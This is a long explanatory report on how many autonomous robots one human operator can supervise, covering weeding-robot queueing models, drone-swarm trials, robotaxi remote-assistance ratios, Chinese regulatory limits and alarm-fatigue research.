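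Porat and colleagues also compare earlier studies that gave the machine different amounts of freedom. Operators managed 4 or 5 vehicles when the machine suggested an action and waited for approval, and 8 to 12 when it acted unless the operator objected in time. A farm could use the second arrangement for harmless decisions, such as going round an unclear object. It would be dangerous to use it for driving over the object, because an operator busy with another robot would approve the plan by not responding.

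### Adding robots, and adding people

An operator who has more robots available does not necessarily use them. Whetten and colleagues had 48 people, aged 19 to 27, carry out a simulated bomb search. Some searched five buildings with 6 robots. Others had an additional 8 robots for clearing mines outdoors. Sixteen people worked alone and the rest worked in pairs.

In a search for bombs in five buildings, people who worked alone with six robots actively controlled only 3.5 of them on average. In pairs, each person controlled 2.2. Pairs found about seven bombs, compared with five for people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. More robots could not speed up the search much because the five buildings did not contain enough separate work. A farm can reach the same limit if ten robots have to queue to turn at one narrow field edge.

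With 14 robots, adding a second operator increased the number of mines cleared only slightly, from 28 to about 30. But people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander, reported 27% less time pressure and were much happier with their performance. Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to explore the value of this spare capacity, and the results indicated that operators can be more effective when they work below their maximum. This supports choosing a fleet well below the fan-out ceiling, though the analysis covered only 20 minutes of the human trial and the participants were novices.

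Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed 35 studies of one person working with several robots, published from 2000 onwards. They left out military studies and swarms that pursue one common goal. In 20 of the 35 studies, no operator had more than five robots. Only nine studies went above ten, and the largest number was 20. Most of the studies concerned search and rescue, and the review does not list farming among the fields covered.

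About half of the studies looked at how the number of robots affected performance, but few tried to find the point at which another robot stops helping. Two proposed a limit of nine robots, and another found that performance levelled off at around six. Both figures are below the waiting model's limit for the invented fleet, but they come from search tasks in which operators often have to plan routes or look for victims in camera images as well as deal with stuck robots. The reviewers also found that some studies reported that automation reduced the operator's workload, while others found that more automation did not necessarily improve the team's results.

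### Underground search teams

DARPA's underground robot competition allowed only one person on each team to communicate with the robots. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes a team, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that usually aimed to send out four to six ground robots.

Much of the work came before the robots started exploring. A mission with four robots involved about 60 setup and deployment tasks, such as starting software and checking sensors. The team had 30 minutes for setup. The number of tasks grew in proportion to the number of robots. Kaufmann and colleagues first built a software assistant that reminded the supervisor what to do next, but found that it created extra interactions and worked poorly with more robots. The improved version did many of the tasks itself.

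Fan-out leaves out the work an operator does before a robot is running. Suppose each robot in the invented fleet needs 6 minutes of the operator's time at the start of the day. The last robot starts after 24 minutes in a fleet of 4, but after 96 minutes in a fleet of 16, and by then the operator will have had many requests from the robots already running. A second person might help the farm more during the first hour than during the whole afternoon.

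*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examines what a supervisor contributes. In 16 real search missions, totalling 10 hours and modelled on the same competition, a mixed team of robots searched for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. An operator could direct the robots in some missions, and in others the robots worked entirely alone.

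The teams with an operator found their first object sooner, found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events. Under routine conditions, however, robots working alone scored about as well. The operators mostly let the robots divide up the work, and stepped in to send them to promising areas or guide them through places where they tended to make errors.

Some of these interventions helped robots that had not signaled a need for help. The fan-out formula assumes that a robot working acceptably needs no attention, so it leaves out time the operator spends improving that robot's plan. An operator with 16 weeding robots would have no time to notice that half of them were working on the cleanest part of the field. Involving a person also had a drawback in the experiment, because the human-robot teams responded more slowly to information the robots sent back.

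Robinson and colleagues reduced that flow of information in the final competition without having to make their detector less sensitive. Software on each robot tracked an object across several camera images and sent the operator fewer candidate reports. If a weeding robot photographs the same clod six times as it approaches, similar software could turn six reports into one. This would lengthen the robot's neglect time without reducing safety, provided that the software does not merge two different objects.

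### One commander and more than a hundred vehicles

The highest ratios come from another DARPA programme, which tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on US military sites. At the last exercise, in November 2021, one user commanded 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report this figure in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, for a system that their own company, Northrop Grumman, built.

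Fan-out shows that this was a different kind of supervision. If each of the 174 vehicles had needed two minutes of individual attention at a time, it would then have had to work alone for 173 × 2 = 346 minutes, or nearly six hours, while the operator attended to the other 173.

The commander could give one order to a whole group. An order such as "survey this building" takes the same effort whether the software sends three drones or thirty. Taranta and colleagues explain the advantage by counting the decisions an operator must make. If robots work independently and each needs its own commands, doubling the number of robots doubles the work. If robots must coordinate closely and the operator has to manage that, the work grows even faster. In their example, two vehicles push the corners of a box, and the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight.

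Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They worked on the programme's other main system, in which a commander wore a virtual reality headset and chose what the swarm should do. Software could select suitable vehicles nearby, and drones with low batteries could swap places with others automatically. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders chose a play and made small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football.

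During the final exercise, wearable sensors recorded signals such as heart rate and posture. An algorithm used these to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range, equivalent to a little over half an hour out of about 17 hours.

The figure is encouraging but less reliable than its precision suggests. It comes from two commanders who had helped develop the system and used it for several hours every week. The algorithm was trained on data from an earlier experiment with a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft. Its visual component came from a model of expected workload rather than a measurement of the commander, which is a weakness when the commander is working in virtual reality. Adams and colleagues also note that workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, though only briefly. These brief overloads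 matter little unless something urgent happens during them.

The ratio also leaves out the people who supported the swarm. Staff changed batteries during missions, and someone carrying a Bluetooth device had to walk through the launch area to reactivate drones that simulated enemies had disabled. A farm planning for one person per hundred robots would also need to plan for who refills the tanks.

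### Why the answers run from two to more than a hundred

A farm could use group commands for part of its work. "Start on the north field", "return to the shed" and "everybody stop" each require one decision, however many robots there are. If planning routes took 10 minutes a day per robot, planning separately for ten robots would take the operator 100 minutes a day, and one group plan might reduce that to 15.

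Group commands do not reduce requests for help in the same way. When one robot stops in front of a dark shape, the operator must look at that shape, and the answer does not help a robot at the other end of the field. The invented fleet's two-minute requests are all of this kind, so better group commands would not reduce the 144 requests from eight robots.

The consequences of missing something differ even more. The drones and ground robots that Adams and colleagues used cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. In the final exercise, the simulated enemies quickly disabled large numbers of them, and the missions continued with the rest. A commander could therefore overlook a failed vehicle without ending the mission, but if an operator overlooks a weeding robot heading for a worker, the worker may be injured.

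The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on how long a problem can wait. Porat and colleagues' operators could check the engine readings of 15 drones because a warning could go unanswered for a few seconds without harm. When guarding a building, they had to see each vehicle as it left, and they had trouble with three screens. Supervising a weeding robot is more like checking engine readings if the robot can always stop safely by itself. It is more like guarding the building if the farm relies on the operator to notice a person in the robot's path.

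The trials' results are therefore consistent. When controlling robots individually, people managed two or three if they had to follow what each one was doing, and perhaps 4 to 12 if the robots did most of the work but still needed separate decisions. The figures above 100 apply when the commander directs groups and can accept losing some of the vehicles. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, likewise consider it impractical to define one manageable number for all swarms. The same questions about the operator's task apply to the ratios used in commercial fleets.

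### An estimate for robots that learn by themselves

Better robots should need less help, and some recent estimates suggest that one person could supervise very many. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained laboratory robot arms on four tasks, such as putting a disk onto a rod. After each attempt, the arm reset the task by taking the objects apart. A person had to help only when this reset failed.

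For each task, they measured how long the robot practised and how long a person spent restoring the scene. They then estimated how busy one operator would be with ten such robots:

utilisation = number of robots × help time / practice time

| Task | Practice time | Help time | Utilisation with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 seconds | 21 seconds | 8.5% |
| Brush | 1,030 seconds | 23 seconds | 22.3% |
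| Mouse | 1,909 seconds | 45 seconds | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 seconds | 42 seconds | 30.8% |

The fan-out formula suggests that one person could serve between 33 and 119 of these robots. Qiao and colleagues got their figures for ten robots by multiplying those for a single robot by ten, and no one supervised ten at once. They point out that the averages put no limit on how long a robot might wait or how many might call for help at the same time.

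The help times also look too short for a person supervising ten robots. On the disk task, the automatic reset worked 80% of the time. If that rate held throughout the robot's 60 practice rounds, the person helped about 12 times, for less than 2 seconds each. That may be long enough for somebody standing beside the arm to put a disk back, but it is hardly long enough for an operator to read an alert, find the right robot and see what has gone wrong. If each of the 12 problems took 30 seconds, ten robots would need 3,600 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of practice, a utilisation of 146%.

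The number of requests is therefore more informative here than the percentages. A robot that needs help 12 times in 41 minutes interrupts its operator about every three and a half minutes, even if each interruption is brief. On a farm, each interaction would take even longer, because the operator may have to cross a field to fix a problem.

### Measuring a farm's own ratio

A farm can replace the invented 30 minutes and 2 minutes with figures from its own robots, but it needs more than one day of data. If one robot sends 20 requests in 600 minutes of work, the average is one every 30 minutes. With so few requests, the true average could be from about 20 to 49 minutes at the 95% confidence level, and the fan-out from 11 to 25. After 200 requests with the same average, the range for the true average narrows to about 26 to 35 minutes.

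Some tests measure the distance between interventions instead of the time. Distance is easy to convert to time if the robot's speed is steady. For example, a robot that moves at half a metre per second and needs help every 900 metres works for 30 minutes between requests. Distance can be misleading if the robot needs help mostly when turning at the ends of rows, because a test in one very long row would then give a much longer distance between interventions than a test of the same robot in a small field with many short rows.

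The farm should time interactions while several robots are running, from the moment the operator turns to one robot until they are ready for the next. It should record waiting time separately. If the measured waits are much longer than the model predicts, the requests are probably arriving in clusters, or the operator is failing to notice some of them.

Eight robots would be a reasonable start for the invented fleet. The operator would be busy about half the time, and robots would wait a little over a minute on average. The farm could go to ten or twelve if waits stayed short in the logs for a whole season, including wet weeks and tall crops. Sixteen would be hard to justify, since the last few robots would spend much of their time waiting and the operator would have almost no time for anything the robots had not reported.

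Any of these ratios also depends on someone covering the operator's breaks. If nobody covered a half-hour lunch, about five of the eight robots would stop and wait. If a colleague who already has eight robots takes over, that person suddenly has sixteen to supervise. Hunt and colleagues tested sudden changes in number with 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and had to say which colour of drone had disappeared. When the number of drones rose by eight from one clip to the next, people were less accurate than when it stayed the same. Small increases did not raise the workload they reported, and sometimes lowered it.

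Spotting a missing dot for seven seconds is very different from supervising weeding robots for a shift, and small changes had modest effects. Still, a farm could easily hand over robots two at a time during the ten minutes before lunch.

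## What supervision ratios are in use, and which do laws require?

Published supervision ratios for commercial fleets range from 3 to 43 vehicles per operator. Almost all are for driverless taxis, and companies differ in what they count as an operator or a vehicle. China has published a limit of three driverless taxis per remote operator, while some other rules specify only what the operator must be able to see and do.

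### Waymo's 43 cars per agent

Waymo kept its staffing numbers confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. That month, Waymo announced that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That works out to about 43 vehicles per agent.

Agents answer from a shared pool rather than each watching 43 cars, and some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If cars on the road average 15 mph (24 km/h), including stops at traffic lights, about 1,600 are out at once, or 23 per agent. The speed is an assumption, but any plausible speed gives far fewer than 43.

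The 70 agents include an event response team in the United States, which works with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions. Fewer than 70 people are therefore available for ordinary questions, which raises the ratio again.

A company could also count all the agents it employs instead of only those on duty. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Waymo would need about 300 agents to keep 70 on duty, which would give it about 10 vehicles per agent.

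Sharing a pool of robots also shortens waits. In the invented weeding fleet, requests wait 1.3 minutes on average when one operator supervises eight robots. If two operators share 16 robots and either can answer any request, the ratio is still eight robots per operator, but the average wait falls to about half a minute because a robot waits only when both operators are busy. A farm with one operator doesn't get this benefit, so it should not expect to match the ratio of a company with 70 operators.

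### WeRide and Pony AI

The Chinese company WeRide (2026) announced in March that its operations in China had gone from 10 vehicles per remote assistant in 2024 to 40. It had more than 800 taxis there in commercial service and testing. If the ratio covers all of them, about 20 assistants are on duty at a time. WeRide did not specify whether the ratio includes parked vehicles.

WeRide attributes its increase from 10 to 40 cars per assistant to a better remote assistance system and to simulations that helped its software deal with rare situations. The ratio can rise because cars ask for help less often or because assistants spend more of their time on requests, and the ratio alone cannot show which happened. For example, if assistants spent 20% of their time on requests in 2024, WeRide could have gone from 10 cars to 40 by letting that share rise to 80%, with no improvement in the cars.

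WeRide may assign far fewer cars to each operator abroad. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, reports one operator for every three WeRide cars in Saudi Arabia. WeRide's results announcement contains no Saudi figure, so this is unconfirmed. If the figure is correct, local conditions or rules affect the ratio at least as much as the technology does.

The figure for Pony AI, another Chinese company, is also second-hand. According to the newsletter *The AV Market Strategist*, excerpted by Human Progress, Pony AI gave a ratio of 20 on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year. Elektroniktidningen, using the same newsletter, still gave 20 after WeRide's announcement in March 2026. Pony AI may have missed its target, or the newsletter may have repeated an old figure.

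One remote operator would have found it hard to supervise 20 of Pony AI's earlier cars. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes Sun Jian, who joined the company in 2021 as a safety operator inside its test cars and later moved to remote assistance. That year, he might have had to take over five or six times a day. At that rate, 20 cars would have needed 100 to 120 takeovers a day, many of them probably too urgent for a remote operator.

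Elektroniktidningen concludes that WeRide has caught up with Waymo, but notes that the companies drive in different places and that their services differ in many details. On its earnings call, WeRide said that each of its taxis in China completes about 15 trips a day, averaging 5 km, so 40 taxis make about 600 trips and carry passengers about 3,000 km a day. Waymo's figures work out at more than 800 rides and 13,000 km a day for each agent post. Waymo's distance includes driving without passengers, which exaggerates the difference, but the companies still appear to differ much more than their ratios of 40 and 43 do.

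Tesla has not given a comparable number. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the company says all its remote operators work in the United States and handle only unusual situations.

### People the ratio leaves out

Driverless taxis need ground staff as well as remote assistants. In China, these "grid" operators help remote staff deal with breakdowns and accidents. WeRide's chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, said on the earnings call that the company had made similar savings on grid operators, but WeRide did not give a ratio for them.

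The number of ground staff depends on the size of the operating area as well as the number of vehicles. Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*, a Vietnamese news report on Chinese driverless taxis, reports that some cities open large areas to driverless taxis but issue few licence plates. Companies there need staff in several places to reach an incident within minutes, even with few cars.

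Farms have the same problem. Ten weeding robots may need one person nearby if they work in one field, but several people if they are scattered across five. A taxi company's ratio is a poor guide to how many robots an operator can supervise if that operator also refills tanks and clears blocked blades.

### China's limit of three

Section VI of the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) requires a ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles "of no less than 1:3". This means each officer may supervise at most three vehicles, as People's Daily Online's *Guideline unveiled to make public use of autonomous driving vehicles safer* also explains.

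The limit applies only to fully autonomous taxis, which may use remote officers in designated areas if the city government approves. Buses and less automated taxis must have an officer on board. Freight vehicles must have one "in principle".

These officers do a different job from Waymo's agents. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025), a research body under the ministry, describes their job in drafting notes for a proposed operating standard. The officer monitors the vehicles and any changes around them during normal driving, and may have to take control of a car or pull it over in an abnormal event. Officers take an alcohol test before a shift, check their console and network connection, and may not leave until the operations centre confirms that they can.

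Three is a plausible limit for that job. In the military trials described earlier, experienced operators could control the missions of no more than three drones. A limit of three would be much stricter than necessary for someone who only responds to occasional requests from cars that can wait safely.

China has reportedly relaxed the limit, but the evidence is weak. The newsletter reprinted by Human Progress says the requirement "has since loosened" but doesn't name a new rule. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences still quoted the limit in January 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had not found a final version to replace the trial one when it published its English translation, dated October 2025.

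Companies nevertheless report much higher ratios, and WeRide's was already 10 in 2024. The guidelines allow local authorities to be stricter than the national text but do not mention letting them be more lenient. There are several possible explanations for the gap:

- The guidelines cover only vehicles that the industry authorities have approved as products. Báo Mới reports that some cities still use test plates, and taxis running on those may fall outside the guidelines.
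- WeRide calls its taxis level 4, which China's national standard classes as "highly" automated. The guidelines permit remote officers only for "fully" automated taxis, or level 5. Read literally, they would require an officer in every level 4 taxi, so local permits must rest on a looser reading or on other rules.
- A company's "remote assistants" may not be the "remote safety officers" whom the guidelines count. KrASIA notes that titles and duties vary between companies.

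The official limit of three does not appear to restrict the largest fleets in practice. No official text confirms that the ministry has withdrawn it.

More recent Chinese measures focus on general safety rather than supervision ratios. After an outage in Wuhan stopped about 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis in March 2026, three government departments called for closer safety supervision and told companies to inspect their own operations, according to Báo Mới. A mandatory safety standard will apply from July 2027. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* reports that manufacturers will have to show that automated driving is as safe as a human driver, and mentions no supervision ratio.

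### Ratios by kind of robot

Rules for other robots range from one operator per machine, as in California's workplace rule for farm equipment, to no stated number, as in the European Union's machinery regulation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules for small drones, which took effect in 2016, allowed a pilot to command only one drone at a time unless the agency granted a waiver.

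| Robot | Place and date | Robots per operator | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines | California, since 1977 | 1, at the controls | Legal requirement | State workplace safety rules |
| Farm machines | European Union, from January 2027 | No fixed number | Legal requirement for a supervisory function | EU machinery regulation |
| Haul trucks | – | – | – | – |
| Delivery robots | – | – | – | – |
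| Small drones | United States, 2016 | 1, unless waived | Legal limit | Part 107 |
| Driverless taxis | China, November 2023 | 3 | Limit in trial guidelines | Chinese Ministry of Transport |
| WeRide taxis | China, 2024 | 10 | Company statement | WeRide |
| WeRide taxis | China, March 2026 | 40 | Company statement | WeRide |
| WeRide taxis | Saudi Arabia, 2026 | 3 | Press report, unconfirmed | Elektroniktidningen |
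| Pony AI taxis | Early 2025 | 20 | Company statement, reported second-hand | Human Progress |
| Waymo taxis | Worldwide, February 2026 | 43 | Calculation from a company statement | Waymo |
| Tesla taxis | United States | – | – | – |

A dash in the table means that no verified figure was found, though a limit may still apply. Anyone planning to run haul trucks needs to check the mine's safety code, and anyone planning to run delivery robots needs to check the city's permit conditions. The drone figure dates from 2016, so drone operators should also check for newer rules and waivers.

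### The case for a fixed limit

An inspector can check a fixed ratio in a few minutes, without understanding the software or deciding what counts as a request for help. For example, a company with 120 driverless taxis on the road and 40 officers at their consoles meets a limit of three taxis per officer. A rule requiring "adequate" supervision is more open to dispute, and the dispute may arise only after someone has been hurt.

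A fixed ratio is also fairly hard to evade if the law specifies exactly whom and what to count. The Chinese guidelines refer to officers and vehicles but do not specify that the officers must be on duty. Suppose a company has 300 taxis in service day and night and employs 100 officers, each working 40 hours a week. On paper, each officer has three taxis, but on average only about 24 officers are at work, so each has 12 or 13. People's Daily Online's wording, that an officer should oversee no more than three vehicles "at a time", would prevent this.

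Competition encourages companies to keep raising their ratios, and a legal limit stops them from setting them too high. According to Longport, Wang Haojun of Pony AI said fleet size and the remote assistance ratio are the keys to expanding driverless services. WeRide told investors that its higher ratio had made labour cost "marginal".

The savings shrink as the ratio rises, however. Suppose a remote post costs $40 an hour. Each vehicle's share is $13.33 with three vehicles per operator, $4 with ten, $1 with 40 and 50 cents with 80. A limit of 40 would therefore cost a company little more than a limit of 80, while a limit of three would cost it far more. On cost at least, this makes a generous fixed limit easier to defend than a strict one.

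A fixed limit also guarantees some spare staff if many vehicles need help at once. A company that staffs for an average day may have very few people to spare when something unusual happens.

### What a fixed limit ignores

A single limit on robots per operator doesn't account for how much help each robot needs. If a law allowed three robots per operator, farms with very different workloads could all comply. In the invented weeding fleet, where each robot needs two minutes of help every half hour, an operator supervising three robots would be busy about 19% of the time. The figure would be under 2% with better robots that need one minute of help every three hours, and 72% with poor robots that need four minutes every ten minutes.

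The law would also give manufacturers less reason to improve their robots. A farm with better robots would have to employ as many operators as a farm with poor ones, so it would have fewer stoppages but would not save on wages. Those savings are often the main reason to buy robots that need little help.

A fixed number can also become outdated quickly. The year after China's ministry published its limit, WeRide was reporting more than three times as many vehicles per person as the limit allows. If regulators keep such a limit but don't enforce it, companies learn that they can ignore it, and it no longer protects anyone from a fleet that does need one person for every three vehicles.

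Safety may not be the only reason for China's limit of three vehicles per person. The newsletter reprinted by Human Progress attributes the limit partly to concern about job losses among millions of taxi drivers, so it is not a reliable measure of how many vehicles one person can safely supervise.

### Limiting the wait instead

A law could limit how long robots wait for an answer and let each company work out how many operators it needs. Suppose the rule is that no more than 5% of requests may wait longer than seven minutes. The waiting model used for the weeding fleet then gives a different maximum for each kind of robot:

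| Average time between requests | Average time to handle one | Most robots for one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 |

Each robot creates the same amount of work in the last two rows, but an operator can supervise fewer robots when the questions are harder, because one long request delays all the requests behind it. A fixed limit of eight robots per operator would suit the second fleet. It would waste staff in the first, and in the last it would leave about 35% of requests waiting longer than seven minutes.

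The right time limit depends on where the robot waits. Seven minutes may be acceptable in a vegetable field but not in a traffic lane. Whatever the limit, the robot still needs its own emergency stop.

A company could meet a time limit by pressing its operators to answer faster. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin could have passed a test that measured only speed. Inspectors could measure both response time and error rate by putting recorded scenes with known answers into the queue, without telling operators which requests are tests.

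A company could also shorten the waits by making its robots less sensitive, so that they send fewer requests but take more risks. A time limit therefore needs a separate test of whether the robots send requests when they should, such as staged obstacles that the inspector chooses.

### Limiting the workload

A regulator could limit utilisation instead, for example to 50% of any working hour. One operator with eight of the invented robots would average 48%, just under the limit, but would exceed it in busier hours. The farm would have to use fewer robots or call in a second person at busy times. A utilisation limit reflects the operator's workload more directly than a ratio does, because frequent requests and difficult requests both raise utilisation.

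It is harder to inspect, though. A company might count only the time between the operator clicking on a request and sending an answer, leaving out the time spent switching between robots. The law would have to define interaction time and require companies to keep the raw records. China's guidelines already require vehicles to record any remote control commands and to send key operating data to the authorities in real time. Adding the time of each request and answer would be a small addition.

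US regulators would first need figures that companies have not disclosed. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that none of the companies that replied to Senator Markey said how often their staff intervene. Markey has asked the road safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation.

### A limit that changes with the evidence

Báo Mới reports that WeRide's chief executive, Han Xu, wants oversight modelled on aviation, in which companies with better safety results could face lighter supervision. WeRide would probably benefit from this, which is a reason to check the results independently rather than reject the idea.

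Chinese authorities are considering similar principles. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi in Cina, arrivano le regole*, an Italian article on the draft revision of China's road safety law, describes stages from a closed track to a pilot taxi service. Progress depends on factors including distance driven, accidents, handling of emergencies and how often people intervene. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's draft *Implementation Measures for Testing and Demonstrating Intelligent Connected Vehicles* would vary the requirements with the level of automation, the risk of the road and the stage of testing.

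A robot that needs few interventions may be working very well, or it may be missing hazards. Regulators should therefore consider accidents and independent tests as well as the intervention rate before they allow more robots per operator.

The most practical rule would probably combine a fixed limit with a way to raise it. A new fleet could start at three robots per operator on duty, which an inspector can verify by counting. The operator could apply for a higher limit after a season of records showing short waits, accurate answers and no pattern of missed hazards. The limit would go back down if a software update or a new kind of terrain made the robots request help more often. The invented weeding fleet could reach a limit of eight after its first season, while a farm using the same robots on rougher ground might have to stay at three.

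## How does the number of reports a day affect safety?

An operator with eight of the hypothetical weeding robots answers 144 requests in a 10-hour day and is busy for 48% of it. The answers may get worse well before the operator runs out of time. Operators may hurry when requests come close together, stop trusting the robots after many false alarms, overlook hazards because real ones are rare, or lose concentration over a long watch. These problems need different remedies. For example, a second operator would reduce the hurry, but both operators would still spend the day checking harmless clods of soil.

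Little of the evidence comes from people supervising robots. Of the 35 studies that Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed, 22 measured the operator's workload, and 18 of those used the same questionnaire. The reviewers conclude that researchers have not studied enough how these systems affect the operator. Many of the better measurements come from chemical plants, clinics and laboratory tests of image screening, so they may not fully apply to a farm.

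### Less time for each report

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a control-room experiment in which researchers at Louisiana State University gave refinery operators and pipeline controllers an hour of simulated alarms, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 every ten minutes. The average time per alarm rose from 19 seconds at the lowest rate to almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue built up. The operators handled high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before by spending less time on low-priority ones.

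In an earlier test, students responded as quickly when they got ten alarms in ten minutes as when they got one, but slowed down at 20. Eight weeding robots send only 2.4 requests in ten minutes, which suggests that this number of requests would not slow an operator down. The published results do not show how often people chose the wrong action.

Giving less time to low-priority alarms makes sense if the priorities are right. In a chemical plant, engineers can set them in advance for each kind of fault. But a robot that mistakes a fawn for a clod of earth might give its report a low priority, and a hurried operator would then skim a report that needed careful attention.

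An employer can also make operators rush. In their replies to Markey, Waymo and Motional both say they measure remote staff's performance partly by handling time. Waymo also scores correctness, and Motional scores successful completion. Tracking time is reasonable because a stopped taxi can block a street. But a manager sees a time for every request and may learn of a wrong answer only occasionally, so the pressure to be quick can easily outweigh the pressure to be right.

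### Distrust after many false alarms

In 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens published two experiments in which 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots, navigated a simulated drone while searching for targets and handling system failures with help from an automatic alert. People did worse at handling failures when an unreliable alert gave false alarms, and worse at their other tasks when it missed failures, perhaps because they were checking the instruments themselves. A farm that makes its robots less sensitive to reduce false alarms may therefore leave operators with less attention for their other work, because they have to watch for problems the robots miss.

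A 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues suggests how much distrust of alarms can reduce people's responses to them. They varied the share of alarms that were real. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms, so if half were real, they answered about half of all alarms.

Only about 5% of a fleet's reports are real, according to the earlier false-alarm calculation. An operator who behaved like Bliss's participants would look properly at one report in 20. A weeding robot's operator cannot ignore the rest, because each robot stands still until someone answers. An operator who distrusts the reports would more likely answer with a quick "drive on", which is more dangerous than not answering.

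Explosions at an Australian gas plant on 25 September 1998 killed two people and injured eight. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, investigators found that control-room operators routinely ignored alarms. There were 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. The daily figure is an average of 13 to 17 an hour, close to the 14 an hour from the eight hypothetical robots. The comparison is rough because several people may have shared the alarms, and ignoring them was only one of the failings at the plant.

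### Missing hazards because they are rare

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when only one in a hundred did. They also decided more quickly that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

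In the invented fleet, about seven of the 144 daily requests, or one in 20, would involve a real hazard. This share is between those in the two harder conditions of the experiment, and adding operators does not change it.

The effect may be smaller on a farm, because the robot can mark the object in question and the operator only has to identify it. Researchers also disagree about what causes the misses. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the additional misses disappeared. Many people had apparently pressed the wrong key out of habit and noticed immediately. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

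An undo button is worth having in either case. If each weeding robot waited two seconds after receiving "drive on", the whole fleet would lose less than five minutes a day. The delay would give the operator time to take back an answer they already knew was wrong.

### Long watches and idle hours

Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

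This applies most directly to operators who watch robots continuously. An operator who receives a request about every four minutes regularly has something specific to look at. However, routine checks of robots that have not requested help are closer to Mackworth's task, since nearly every check finds nothing wrong. In Porat and colleagues' study, manual checks exhausted the drone operators in less than an hour.

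Too few reports can also be a problem. In a 2013 study by Mary Cummings and colleagues, people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted for almost half of the time.

Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and one of them did nearly as well as the top performer by regularly switching attention back to the screen. A farm could therefore give an operator who has little to do other work that is easy to pause, such as planning routes, and make alerts loud enough to interrupt it.

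Operators find it harder to keep up a skill they rarely use. Waymo's agents have used the tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road only in training. They recertify every six months, and their training includes simulations that use recordings of real events. As weeding robots improve, the easy questions will disappear first, so operators will get less practice and the remaining questions will be harder. An operator who has seen only two real hazards all summer may need regular exercises to be able to recognise another.

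### The alarm guidelines used in chemical plants

Published guidelines for chemical plants and refineries limit how many alarms one operator should receive. The best known are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield, a member of the committee responsible for ISA-18.2, gives the usual figures. About 150 alarms in 24 hours is likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the "maximum manageable".

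Both figures are rounded. One alarm every ten minutes makes 144 in 24 hours, and two make 288. They apply to one operator position, which several people may staff in turn over the day. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reproduce EEMUA's ratings for normal operation:

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Alarms per hour | Alarms in 24 hours | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
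| Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 6 | Fewer than 144 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| 1 to 2 | 6 to 12 | 144 to 288 | Manageable |
| 2 to 5 | 12 to 30 | 288 to 720 | Possibly over-demanding |
| 5 to 10 | 30 to 60 | 720 to 1,440 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| More than 10 | More than 60 | More than 1,440 | Very likely to be unacceptable |

EEMUA had left the band from two to five without a rating, and Reising and Montgomery's study team added "possibly over-demanding".

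The invented fleet sends 144 requests in a 10-hour day, or 2.4 every ten minutes, which is 20% above the manageable maximum. That total would be within the acceptable limit if it were spread over 24 hours, but for a 10-hour day the acceptable limit is 60 requests and the manageable maximum is 120. By the waiting model, a fleet of six robots would send about 110 requests a day and stay below the manageable maximum. To stay within the acceptable limit, the fleet could have only three robots, which would send about 56.

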